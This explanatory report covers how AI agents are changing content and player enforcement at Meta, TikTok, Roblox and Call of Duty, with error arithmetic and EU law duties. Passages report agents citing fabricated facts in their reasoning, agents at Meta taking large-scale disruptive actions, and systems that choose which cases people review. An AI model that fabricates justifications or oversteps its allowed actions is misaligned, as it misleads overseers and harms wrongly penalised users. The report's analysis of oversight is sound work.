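# Governing AI agents in trust and safety teams: decision rights and accountability in content and player enforcement

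## What does a trust and safety team decide, and what changes when AI acts on its own?

A trust and safety team writes the rules of conduct for users of an online service, enforces them and handles abuse. Social networks, marketplaces, video sites and makers of multiplayer games all have such teams. Users mostly see the team's enforcement actions. An enforcement action is anything the company does to content or an account for breaking the rules, such as a warning, a mute, a deleted post or a permanent ban. Player enforcement is action against the accounts of online game players for cheating or misconduct.

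Platforms have long used software in enforcement. In July 2026, EFF, the American digital rights group, traced the history from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through Facebook's use of AI against extremist content in 2017, to the pandemic of 2020, when platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied much more on automation. EFF now calls automated moderation the norm. Much of that AI was assistive, meaning that it flagged, ranked or recommended, and a person made the decision. By contrast, an AI agent gathers information, chooses an action and carries it out through the company's own tools, without needing anyone to approve the individual case. People at the company still make decisions about enforcement, but they make them earlier, and often in a different department. It therefore matters who holds each decision right, which is the recognised authority of a named team or person to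 make a particular decision. Even a small case involves many decision rights.

### A slur in a game lobby, from rule to correction

Suppose a player in an online shooter shouts a racial slur at a teammate over voice chat.

Companies write their rules for player conduct long before a match starts. According to *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, this is the job of a content policy team (called safety policy at many companies), which tries to reflect the company's values and comply with the law. Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy*, which governs one of the largest shooter series, prohibits "aggressive, offensive, derogatory, or culturally charged language" and treats harassment as an extreme offence. Lawyers are also involved early, because the company has to settle whether it may listen to players. Riot Games' *VALORANT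 Voice Evaluation Update* explains that the company changed its privacy notice and terms of service before it recorded any voice chat in its shooter VALORANT.

Next the company has to find out that the slur happened. Riot's system records and evaluates voice when another player files a report. Call of Duty instead scans voice chat with ToxMod, a product of the Boston start-up Modulate. *Hearing the Problem*, a New York University case study (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), explains that the software listens lightly for early signs of trouble, such as shouting, crying or a player who has gone unusually quiet, and analyses the conversation closely only when it detects one. Call of Duty (2024) found that only one in five users had reported the abusive speech that its scanning detected, so a company that waits for reports will never hear about most of it. Product managers, who set the strategy for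 reducing a given kind of abuse, and engineers, who build the models and the review tools, choose between the two designs together, months before an incident occurs.

The team then judges whether the speech broke the rule in the context of the conversation. In Olaizola Rosenblat's fictional scenario about an extremist recruiting a 13-year-old, ToxMod gives the conversation a high severity score and sends a recording and transcript to a moderator. The system restricts the speaker's communication until the moderator finishes reviewing the case. Moderators usually work in operations, the team that runs daily review, trains reviewers, checks the quality of their work and manages any outside vendor.

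Choosing a penalty is a separate decision from judging whether a player broke the rules. Ofcom's *Interactive Services Model (ISM)*, an account of how games work prepared for the British communications regulator, describes companies using a matrix that sets the sanction according to the type of offence and the player's number of offences. At some companies people make every penalty decision, while at others an automated system issues warnings and minor penalties and people decide the severe ones. Roblox, the game platform popular with children, automated both judgement and penalty for voice. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes one model that detects the violation and passes its output to another, which picks the consequence.

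If the speech was a credible threat, or an adult grooming a child, the case also goes to compliance and law enforcement response, the staff who assess legal requests and deal with the police. The next step is to notify the player. Most players learn what they did and what penalty they received, but Ofcom notes that a company may deliberately stay silent after reporting someone to the authorities, to avoid tipping them off.

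People usually handle appeals, and the company can lift, change or uphold the penalty. Not every penalty can be appealed. Activision accepts appeals only against permanent bans, so a player whom the system mutes by mistake has no formal way to complain and has to wait for the mute to end. Roblox (2025) offers an appeal in the voice notification.

Correction includes undoing the penalty and fixing whatever produced it. When Roblox reverses a decision on appeal, it adds the example to the data that trains the system. A company that refuses appeals against small penalties therefore seems to lose a source of labelled mistakes for the penalties it is most likely to automate. Data scientists can partly make up for this loss by measuring violations and errors in their own samples.

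### From a warning to a permanent ban

Call of Duty's penalties escalate from a warning to a mute in public chat, a forced username change, exclusion from ranked play, temporary bans and finally a permanent ban, which can cover past and future games in the series. A hardware ban locks the console or computer. Other games add penalties specific to gaming. Riot Games' *VALORANT Behavior Detection and Penalty Updates* lists lost experience points, ranking deductions and longer waits for a match. Ofcom also describes the shadow ban, which puts offenders in lobbies with one another.

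The order of severity is less clear than this suggests. A hardware ban can affect someone who buys the device second-hand, and Activision warns buyers about this. Its "limited matchmaking" penalty, which confines an account to lobbies with other restricted accounts, also applies to friends who join that player's party. Activision tells the players concerned that the reason is "suspicious activity", so it can restrict them before anyone has concluded that they cheated.

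Most of the actions these teams take are minor. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reported over 8 million warnings and over 8.3 million enforcements, such as chat restrictions and forced renames, in the roughly thirteen months after the launch of Black Ops 6. That is about 40,000 actions a day. Activision did not say in the report how many of these actions a person had reviewed.

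### Why games punish the account and social media removes the post

Social networks usually enforce their rules against pieces of content. A post stays up until someone takes it down, and people come across it over hours or days, so removing it early prevents most of the harm. Speech in a match leaves nothing to remove once everyone in the lobby has heard it. Bradshaw and Jackson (2026), in *Trust, Play, and Platforms*, call this difference "synchronicity" and cautiously suggest that it explains why game companies act more on accounts. Their evidence is that Microsoft's transparency report for the first half of 2024 shows many more actions against accounts than Meta's reports, which mostly count content.

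I think the pattern within games supports them.

Typed chat passes through a filter before it reaches other players, so the company can treat it as content. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) reports over 45 million blocked text messages in under a year. Roblox blocks text within milliseconds but cannot do the same with speech, so it warns the speaker within about 15 seconds and removes voice chat if the behaviour continues. Livestreaming also blurs the line between content and behaviour, because it is social media that happens live.

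Game companies also have to police conduct that involves no content. Activision defines griefing as "purposefully" stopping others from playing the game as intended, but a match log doesn't record purpose. Bradshaw and Jackson point out that beginners die and lose often, as do players who throw a match to spite their team, and automated systems have confused the two. Riot has a related problem with players who drop out mid-match, so it is lenient about an occasional lost connection and punishes repeated ones. Counting repetitions doesn't help identify players who lose on purpose, because beginners also lose repeatedly.

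### Filters, classifiers, language models and agents

The word "AI" in a company's enforcement policy can refer to very different software, and the kind matters for who is really deciding.

A keyword filter blocks whatever matches a list. Whoever edits the list decides what to block, and anyone can read it to see why a message was blocked. A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and returns a score. Platforms have used these classifiers since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). The rule a classifier applies depends partly on the written rule and partly on how the people or machines who labelled the examples interpreted it. Changing it means labelling and training again.

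A large language model can read the policy itself. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Given only short definitions of each kind of violation, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the flagging. A policy writer can therefore change thousands of outcomes the same afternoon by editing a paragraph, without involving an engineer. Language models are also used beyond detection. In a discussion summarised in Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, participants described using them to help shape policy, manage appeals and draft notices to users.

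Older tools remain in use because they are faster. One open model in the Bluesky tests processed about 49 posts a minute when given the full policy. Roblox's voice system handles up to 10,000 requests a second, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (Roblox, 2026). The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but a sensible design runs the fast classifier first and sends only the cases it flags to the language model.

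An AI agent also investigates and acts. In the slur case it might pull the player's record, listen to the minute before the outburst, read the teammates' reports and then apply a mute. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026), a paper on checking agent designs before use, describes how such a system could punish the same act four times. One slur may set off a voice flag and three player reports, and the system may adjust the player's standing after each one separately. The paper proposes combining the evidence first, then having a decision stage weigh it against prior violations before any penalty.

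*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cases where the obvious reading was often wrong and the decisive evidence was in a user's history or an internal log. Agents tended to look in the right area but miss the fact that mattered, and in 12.6% of runs they cited fabricated facts. On the Reddit moderation tasks, the best model scored 77% for its decisions but only 30% for the reasoning behind them. Because the tasks were designed to mislead and newer models have overtaken the ones tested, these figures are poor estimates of error in an ordinary queue today. The gap between decision and reasoning is more worrying for a company that plans to check its agent by reading the agent's explanations.

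### From flagging a case to rewriting the rules

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines from a distance. A recent version for AI, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, names each level after the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, through approver, who steps in for risky actions, to observer, who can watch the logs and use an off switch. In enforcement the user is the moderator, and the scale does not include the player subject to the decision.

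For enforcement work a plainer scale is more useful, with each step defined by what the system does to a case.

| What the system does | Human decision that disappears | Decision that moves into design |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a case | Which cases to look at | Which signals count as suspicious |
| Recommends a verdict and penalty | The first, unprompted reading of the case | How to word the policy for the model; what evidence to show the reviewer |
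| Acts unless stopped | The decision to go ahead | How long the reviewer has to object, and who is on duty |
| Acts and reports | Any decision on the individual case | The threshold, the permitted penalties, the sample people check later |
| Changes its own rules or queues | What the standard is, and what people get to see | What the system may change, and who can reverse it |

The threshold is the estimated probability of a violation above which the system acts without human approval. Moderators judge by habit how sure they need to be before acting, and each has a slightly different standard. For an automated system, somebody has to choose a specific number.

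When an AI system moves from recommending actions to acting unless stopped, people must intervene to prevent an action instead of to approve it, so a pending ban that nobody reads takes effect. Even where the company requires approval, Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "meaningless approvals" from people who have stopped paying attention. A system in a cautious row of the table can therefore behave like one further down.

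A single product can also occupy several rows. In the Call of Duty scenario, the software acts and reports when it restricts the speaker's chat, but only flags cases for heavier penalties. A description of how autonomous a moderation system is should therefore specify the penalty.

Modest forms of what the last row describes already exist. Ofcom describes moderation systems that add new terms to their own databases based on moderators' past decisions, and Roblox said in 2025 that it was exploring rules that AI would create automatically from user reports. Control over queues deserves as much care as control over rules, because when a system chooses which cases people review, they can find its mistakes only in those cases.

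These changes alter each team's work. Stamos (2026) describes operations as moving from managing vendors to managing "AI pipelines with human review for edge cases" in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a Stanford lecture given weeks after Meta announced that AI would replace much of its outside moderation workforce. Engineers used to build tools for the people who decided cases, but now they set values that determine the outcomes. Policy writers now write for an AI that will apply their text literally and immediately.

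### One ban in six

When a system acts alone, its errors lead directly to penalties, and it is easy to miscalculate how many. Suppose a game has 10 million accounts, 50,000 of which belong to cheaters. An anti-cheat system catches 95% of the cheaters, wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts, and bans every account it flags.

| | Banned | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats (50,000) | 47,500 | 2,500 |
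| Does not cheat (9,950,000) | 9,950 | 9,940,050 |

The 9,950 are wrongful actions, or false positives: enforcement against people who did not break the rules. The 2,500 are missed violations, or false negatives. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{47{,}500}{47{,}500 + 9{,}950} \approx 0.83$$

About one ban in six is therefore wrong, even though the system mistakenly bans only one honest player in a thousand. Both figures are accurate because the first is a share of all bans and the second is a share of all honest players, so a company could publish only the more flattering one without lying. Honest players outnumber cheats by 199 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many wrongful bans. If only 5,000 accounts cheated, the same system would make 4,750 correct bans and 9,995 wrongful ones, and about two bans in three would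 be wrong.

Real systems show the same effect. Roblox warned in 2024 that false positives were more likely when its classifier scanned all voice chat than when it checked only speech that players had reported, where violations are common. Majumdar and colleagues found that language models' precision was about 0.87 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which actually broke the rules. On random posts, 2.7% of which broke the rules, precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows the mix of cases it was measured on.

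Roblox's newest open voice model catches 61% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of clips break the rules. Among 10,000 clips, the model would then flag 61 correctly and 99 wrongly. That many wrong flags might be tolerable if each led only to an on-screen warning, but plainly not if each led to a ban.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the invented game raises it, so that the system wrongly flags 0.05% of honest players but catches only 85% of cheats. Wrongful bans fall by 4,975, and 5,000 more cheats go on playing. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to ban an honest player than to leave a cheat in the game, which engineers can't work out from the data. Roblox has said publicly that it prefers to err on the side of removal when it moderates content. It trains its systems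 to miss as little as possible, then works to reduce false positives.

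## What has handing enforcement to AI gained and cost so far?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case of a company giving AI decisions its reviewers used to make. The evidence comes from Meta's own tests, its regular enforcement statistics, and employees who think the change is going badly. TikTok reports automating nearly all of its removals. Game companies publish figures that are harder to compare.

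### Meta's change of reviewers

For years, classifiers removed posts on Facebook and passed uncertain cases to people. Large language models are now taking over many of the cases that people used to decide. In May 2025 Meta wrote that these models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) named one such area, spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities.

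The general announcement came in March 2026. Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta supported the plan with results from early tests:

- The AI caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
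- It found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- Views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, the Financial Times reported. Meta was aiming for 90% by the end of 2026 for certain types of content, according to two accounts of that story, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A third account, Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, leaves out the limit to certain types of content and concludes that AI will soon make virtually all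 decisions about posts and ads. The narrower version is safer to rely on.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the results were a "mess". They said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said users now had more trouble getting mistakes fixed. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta's count of moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today.

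These employees are anonymous, they gave no error counts, and their colleagues were losing their jobs. But insiders can see decisions that outsiders cannot, and insiders had made much the same complaint to the Financial Times five months earlier. Meta rejects the criticism and told the Guardian that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations.

### Half of which decisions?

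The 50% figure covers the requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, a small part of all enforcement. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, shows how the work was divided in the first half of 2025. The figures here cover removals of ordinary posts in the EU, excluding ads and marketplace listings.

| Type of violation | Removals | Automated |
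|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and explicit language | 0.6 million | 78% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All types, including others | 23.8 million | 81% |

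Automated systems were already making four in five removals. Excluding spam, which made up nearly half of all removals, the automated share was 66%. People still decided most cases of bullying and threats, where the meaning of a sentence often depends on who is talking to whom.

People made about 4.5 million of these removals. If language models had made half of them instead, the automated share would have risen from 81% to 91%, and if they had made nine in ten, to 98%. This is only a rough guide, because many review requests don't lead to a removal. The modest change in the total would come from the most difficult categories. It also matters which half the models took, because handing over the leftover nudity cases is a much smaller step than handing over the threats, and both would count towards the 50%.

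Even the share of moderation that is automated is uncertain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier studies that compared platforms' reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports, but recorded their actions in the database as not fully automated. The EU has since standardised the reports. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first standardised batch, for the second half of 2025, against 630 million database entries from eight platforms, and found problems with the data from all eight.

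### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

In November, Meta gave the Guardian two figures from what it called its "latest tests", but the Financial Times had printed the same numbers in June. Either the systems had not improved in five months or the tests were not new. Meta was also changing models at the time. The Decoder reports that staff had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently been told to switch to Meta's own Muse Spark. Error rates depend on the model and its instructions, so a figure measured on one model may not hold for its replacement.

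The averages are also far below the results that Meta chose to announce in March. For adult solicitation, detections doubled and mistakes fell by 60%, whereas the average across policies was 10% more detections and 13% fewer mistakes. If the tests are comparable, the AI must have improved much less in some other areas, and may have done worse than people in a few.

The other March results are hard to interpret without a baseline. Meta did not say how many login scams there were in total, so 5,000 a day could be most of them or very few. By comparison, Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 435,000 a day, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The fall in reports about celebrity impersonation covers only the most impersonated people, and impostors can switch to less famous names. The 7% fall in views of bad ads is less striking but probably the most informative,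 because Meta measured it after testing the system more broadly and it reflects what users saw.

It is also unclear which people the AI outperformed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys a system only once it does better than current methods. This probably means that experienced reviewers supply the correct answers and the AI is measured against ordinary reviewers. Doing better than ordinary reviewers is worthwhile, but Meta could also have reduced mistakes by sending more cases to its experienced reviewers, and it has not published a comparison with that option.

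Any such test needs a judge who is more reliable than the people being tested. The experiment by Majumdar and colleagues on Bluesky posts treated human annotators' labels as the truth, so a model could at best match the annotators, and the results can't confirm or refute Meta's claim. The models' precision dropped on random posts, which shows how much the choice of posts matters. Meta has not said what mix it used.

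Suppose that human reviewers remove a million posts and are wrong about 100,000 of them. An AI with 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more correct ones would remove 87,000 posts wrongly and 990,000 correctly, an improvement on both counts. But because AI review is cheap, a company may be tempted to review more posts. If it checked twice as many of the same kind, wrongful removals would rise to 174,000, even though each decision was more reliable.

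An average can also conceal a group of users for whom things got worse. Suppose people are wrong in 10% of removals in every language. The AI is wrong in 8% of removals in the large languages, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and in 15% of removals in the small ones:

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 8.7\%$$

That is 13% below the human rate of 10%, but speakers of the small languages now face 50% more mistakes than before. Meta's average and its employees' complaint about languages other than English could therefore both be accurate.

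Error rates for each language and each type of violation, with sample sizes, would settle the matter, but Meta's two March announcements include neither. Within days, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for something similar. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

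### Accuracy outside the tests

Meta's regular statistics are better evidence than its tests because they cover real removals. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook, where about one removal in eleven was still wrong, and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision therefore held steady on Facebook and rose by up to five points on Instagram while language models were taking over much of the review work. This is the strongest public evidence in Meta's favor, and it counts against any claim that moderation as a whole has collapsed.

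It is weaker evidence about the language models themselves. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it acted on and has people label it, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties. The figure combines decisions by classifiers, language models and people, across most kinds of violation. Bullying made up about 6% of Facebook's EU removals in the table above. If its share were similar worldwide, a fall in bullying precision from 90% to 70% would lower overall precision by only about one point.

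Meta had also changed what it enforces. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and it reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had since halved. This drop came before most of the handover to language models. A company that stops policing doubtful cases makes fewer wrongful removals, whether people or AI review the content, so some of the later improvement may also come from the change in policy.

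Precision doesn't measure missed violations. To track those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

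However, Meta changed how it measures prevalence in the same period. In March 2026 it said it was starting to use AI to help with the measurement and that its next reports would reflect this. It had already attributed some earlier increases to retraining its reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. A change of three hundredths of a percentage point could therefore come partly from changes in measurement. If similar models are used for enforcement and measurement, a kind of violation they fail to recognise would stay on the site and be missing from the estimate of what is left.

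### TikTok, Roblox and Call of Duty

Each quarter, TikTok publishes how many videos it removed worldwide, how many of those automated systems detected and removed, and how many it later restored. The figures below come from ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*, IT-Online, and APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026).

| Quarter | Videos removed | Automated | Put back |
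|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189.6 million | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87.0% | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 4.8% |

Removals outside the automated category fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million between the last two rows, and the share of videos put back did not change. These figures suggest that TikTok automated most of its remaining removals in a single quarter without making more mistakes, but a shift this sudden could also reflect a change in how the company counts.

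The share of removed content that was put back, under 5% in TikTok (2026), is closer to a minimum error rate than to the measure of accuracy TikTok presents it as, because it includes only the mistakes that a further review uncovered. Many people never appeal. When EU users have appealed moderation decisions under the current law, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions, according to the European Commission.

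TikTok reports a direct estimate of how accurate its automated enforcement is in the EU. In the second half of 2025, its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions later proved correct, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes out of 112 million removals. This error rate is half the share of videos that TikTok restored worldwide, which is odd if the restored share is a minimum estimate of errors. The difference may be partly because the EU total also includes comments, livestreams and ads.

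TikTok has also cut its human moderators for the EU by 41% in two years, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, 2024) to 3,738 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). The whole decline came before 2026, and TikTok then added 64 moderators in the half-year when its worldwide automated share jumped.

People could never have done most of this work in games. Roblox peaks at 10,000 voice requests a second, and if a person took 30 seconds to hear and judge each one, Roblox would need 300,000 people listening at once. Without automation, it would have to rely on players' reports, which miss most abuse.

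The game companies' figures also measure different things. Roblox publishes detection and false positive rates for its voice model. Unlike TikTok's figures on reinstated videos, these rates account for missed violations, but they come from tests of the model and do not measure how many players Roblox has wrongly punished. Activision counts millions of lighter penalties in Call of Duty but hears no appeals against them, so it has no overturn rate (the share of appealed actions that a company reverses) for those penalties.

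### Speed, languages and sparing reviewers

Speed is the least disputed benefit. In the first half of 2025, Facebook had people process every notice of illegal content from EU users and took a median of 9.2 hours to act. Roblox warns an abusive speaker within about 15 seconds. A nine-hour wait may be acceptable for a defamation complaint, but it is too late to help players whose match has already ended.

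AI can also combine clues that would look innocent to a reviewer who saw only one of them. In an example from Meta, an account had a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, and the AI detected that someone had taken it over.

Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't show how well the systems work in each language. For small languages, though, the alternative may be no qualified reviewer. In 2024 Kroet found that TikTok had no specialist moderators for Maltese or Irish, both official EU languages. A mediocre model could well improve on that, provided the company doesn't let it remove posts as freely as in English.

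Sparing reviewers from graphic content is the benefit of AI enforcement that depends least on accuracy. Someone who no longer has to watch hours of graphic violence is better off even if the model makes as many mistakes as people did. Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the jobs it wants AI to take, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs count this as a real advantage. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the awkward position of critics, who object to the trauma when people do the work and to the lost jobs and accountability when AI does it. Heer answers that both problems follow from Meta's decision to build platforms of this size.

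The relief may also be uneven. Meta is leaving the most serious decisions, such as reports to law enforcement, to people, so the smaller teams that remain could spend more of their day on the worst material.

### Mistakes that all go the same way

Meta also claims consistency as an advantage, and it is valuable when the system is right. Human reviewers disagree, so two people who post the same joke can get different results. But the disagreement also limits the damage from any one misunderstanding. Suppose a harmless new slang phrase appears in 100,000 posts and 5% of reviewers take it for a threat. They remove about 5,000 posts, and anyone who compares the decisions can see that they conflict. A single model that misclassifies the phrase could remove all 100,000, leaving no conflicting decisions to reveal the mistake.

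Software faults have a similar effect. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms for what the company called "a very brief period", though it did not say how many posts this affected. A thousand human reviewers are very unlikely to all start making twice as many mistakes on the same day. But engineers can fix a bug for every user at once, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand people.

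### The people who know what a mistake looks like

Cutting reviewers also removes expertise that the AI depends on. Meta's language models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Meta also relies on human labellers for its precision figures. Slang and scams keep changing, and with fewer experienced reviewers, Meta has fewer people to supply new examples or notice when the models are out of date. Meta says it will strengthen its in-house specialists, but the employees who spoke to the Guardian described the opposite. One had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and then learned that Meta had disbanded them.

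The cuts to moderation coincided with a much broader plan at Meta. In August 2026 Reuters revealed Project OT, under which the company explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and having AI agents do the work, supervised by small groups of staff. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 20 people with knowledge of the company. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams. In May, hours before the first wave of job cuts began, Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second wave planned for November. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles.

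Reuters also obtained internal figures on the agents' performance, which mostly concern programming and so are indirect evidence about moderation. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while new or upgraded features for users rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%. An internal post in April described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on the data.

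Whether the agents were careless depends on whether incidents are compared with code changes or with features that reached users. There were 3.2 times as many code changes and 1.4 times as many incidents, so incidents per change fell by more than half, while incidents per feature stayed about the same. Either way, staff had more incidents to deal with. In July Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not progressed as fast over the previous four months as the company expected.

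### Who gets the savings

The Financial Times reported that AI moderation should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change and cites quality instead. Whatever Meta's motive, cheap review can be profitable even when it is less accurate.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a human review costs 20 cents and an AI review costs one cent, so AI review saves the company $19 per hundred decisions. If each extra mistake costs the company $2 in support and appeals, AI review saves money until it makes more than 9.5 extra mistakes per hundred decisions. If users' losses, such as a week's sales from a small shop's page, bring the full cost of an average mistake to $20, the saving is gone after about one extra mistake per hundred. A company that counts only its own costs would accept ten times as many extra mistakes as one that also counts its users' losses.

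## What does the law already require of automated enforcement?

European law requires much more of automated enforcement than American law does. It makes companies bear some of the losses they would leave out of a purely commercial calculation. It mostly applies after an automated system has acted, when users gain the right to receive an explanation, complain and sometimes claim compensation. For decisions with serious consequences, EU privacy law also limits what a computer may decide alone.

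### What the Digital Services Act gives users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the main EU law on moderation. It lets companies use software to remove a post or suspend an account without a person's approval, but it imposes duties on them when they do.

Article 14 requires a company's terms of service to describe its moderation tools, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review", so a company that replaces reviewers with an AI agent may have to rewrite its terms. Article 14 also requires the company to enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights. A permanent ban for one mild insult would be hard to defend as proportionate, whether a person or a model issued it.

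Article 17 requires the company to send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility, suspends payments, or suspends all or part of the service or the account. The statement must give the facts, the rule, the duration where relevant, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether automated means detected the content or helped to make the decision. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover bulk deceptive advertising and orders from authorities.

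Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Complaint handling is the only stage of moderation at which the DSA requires human involvement. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the text, shows that "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, and that platforms may not leave those decisions entirely to automated systems. This wording doesn't prevent platforms from using AI to sort complaints and draft replies, and it doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each complaint.

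The staffing this requires can be modest. Suppose a game takes 10,000 automated actions a day against European players, 3% of them complain, and each complaint takes ten minutes to review. Handling the complaints would take 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people. Reviewing every action beforehand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200 people.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which charge users little or nothing. The platform has to take part in good faith and pays the body's fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can also go to court.

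Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. It does not define either measure, so the company in the earlier anti-cheat example could report its error rate as 0.1% of honest players or 17% of bans. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report twice a year and break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown would help to test the complaint from Meta's employees about languages other than English, though only for European languages.

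### Which companies and games it covers

The DSA has no exemption for games, but its duties depend on what a service does with users' content. The complaint and dispute duties apply to "online platforms", which store content for users and spread it to the public. Roblox, where users publish games for anyone to play, fits that description. Voice chat among ten players in a match may not, because the DSA treats communication among a limited group chosen by the sender as private. A feature that only stores users' content still falls under Articles 14 and 17.

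The obligations also depend on size. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million are exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21, unless the strictest rules apply to their service. Exempt companies must still enforce their rules proportionately and give users a statement of reasons.

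These distinctions could affect Activision, which hears appeals only against permanent bans. If the chat in one of its games counts as an online platform, a European player could also complain about a mute, because Article 20 covers partial suspensions.

It is less clear how the DSA applies to cheating. Articles 17 and 20 cover action against "information" that a user provides, but using an aimbot, a program that aims for the player, is conduct. A player whom an anti-cheat system bans by mistake may therefore have weaker rights under the DSA than a player muted for a slur. Privacy law does not distinguish between information and conduct in this way.

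### When a computer may not decide alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Small companies are not exempt.

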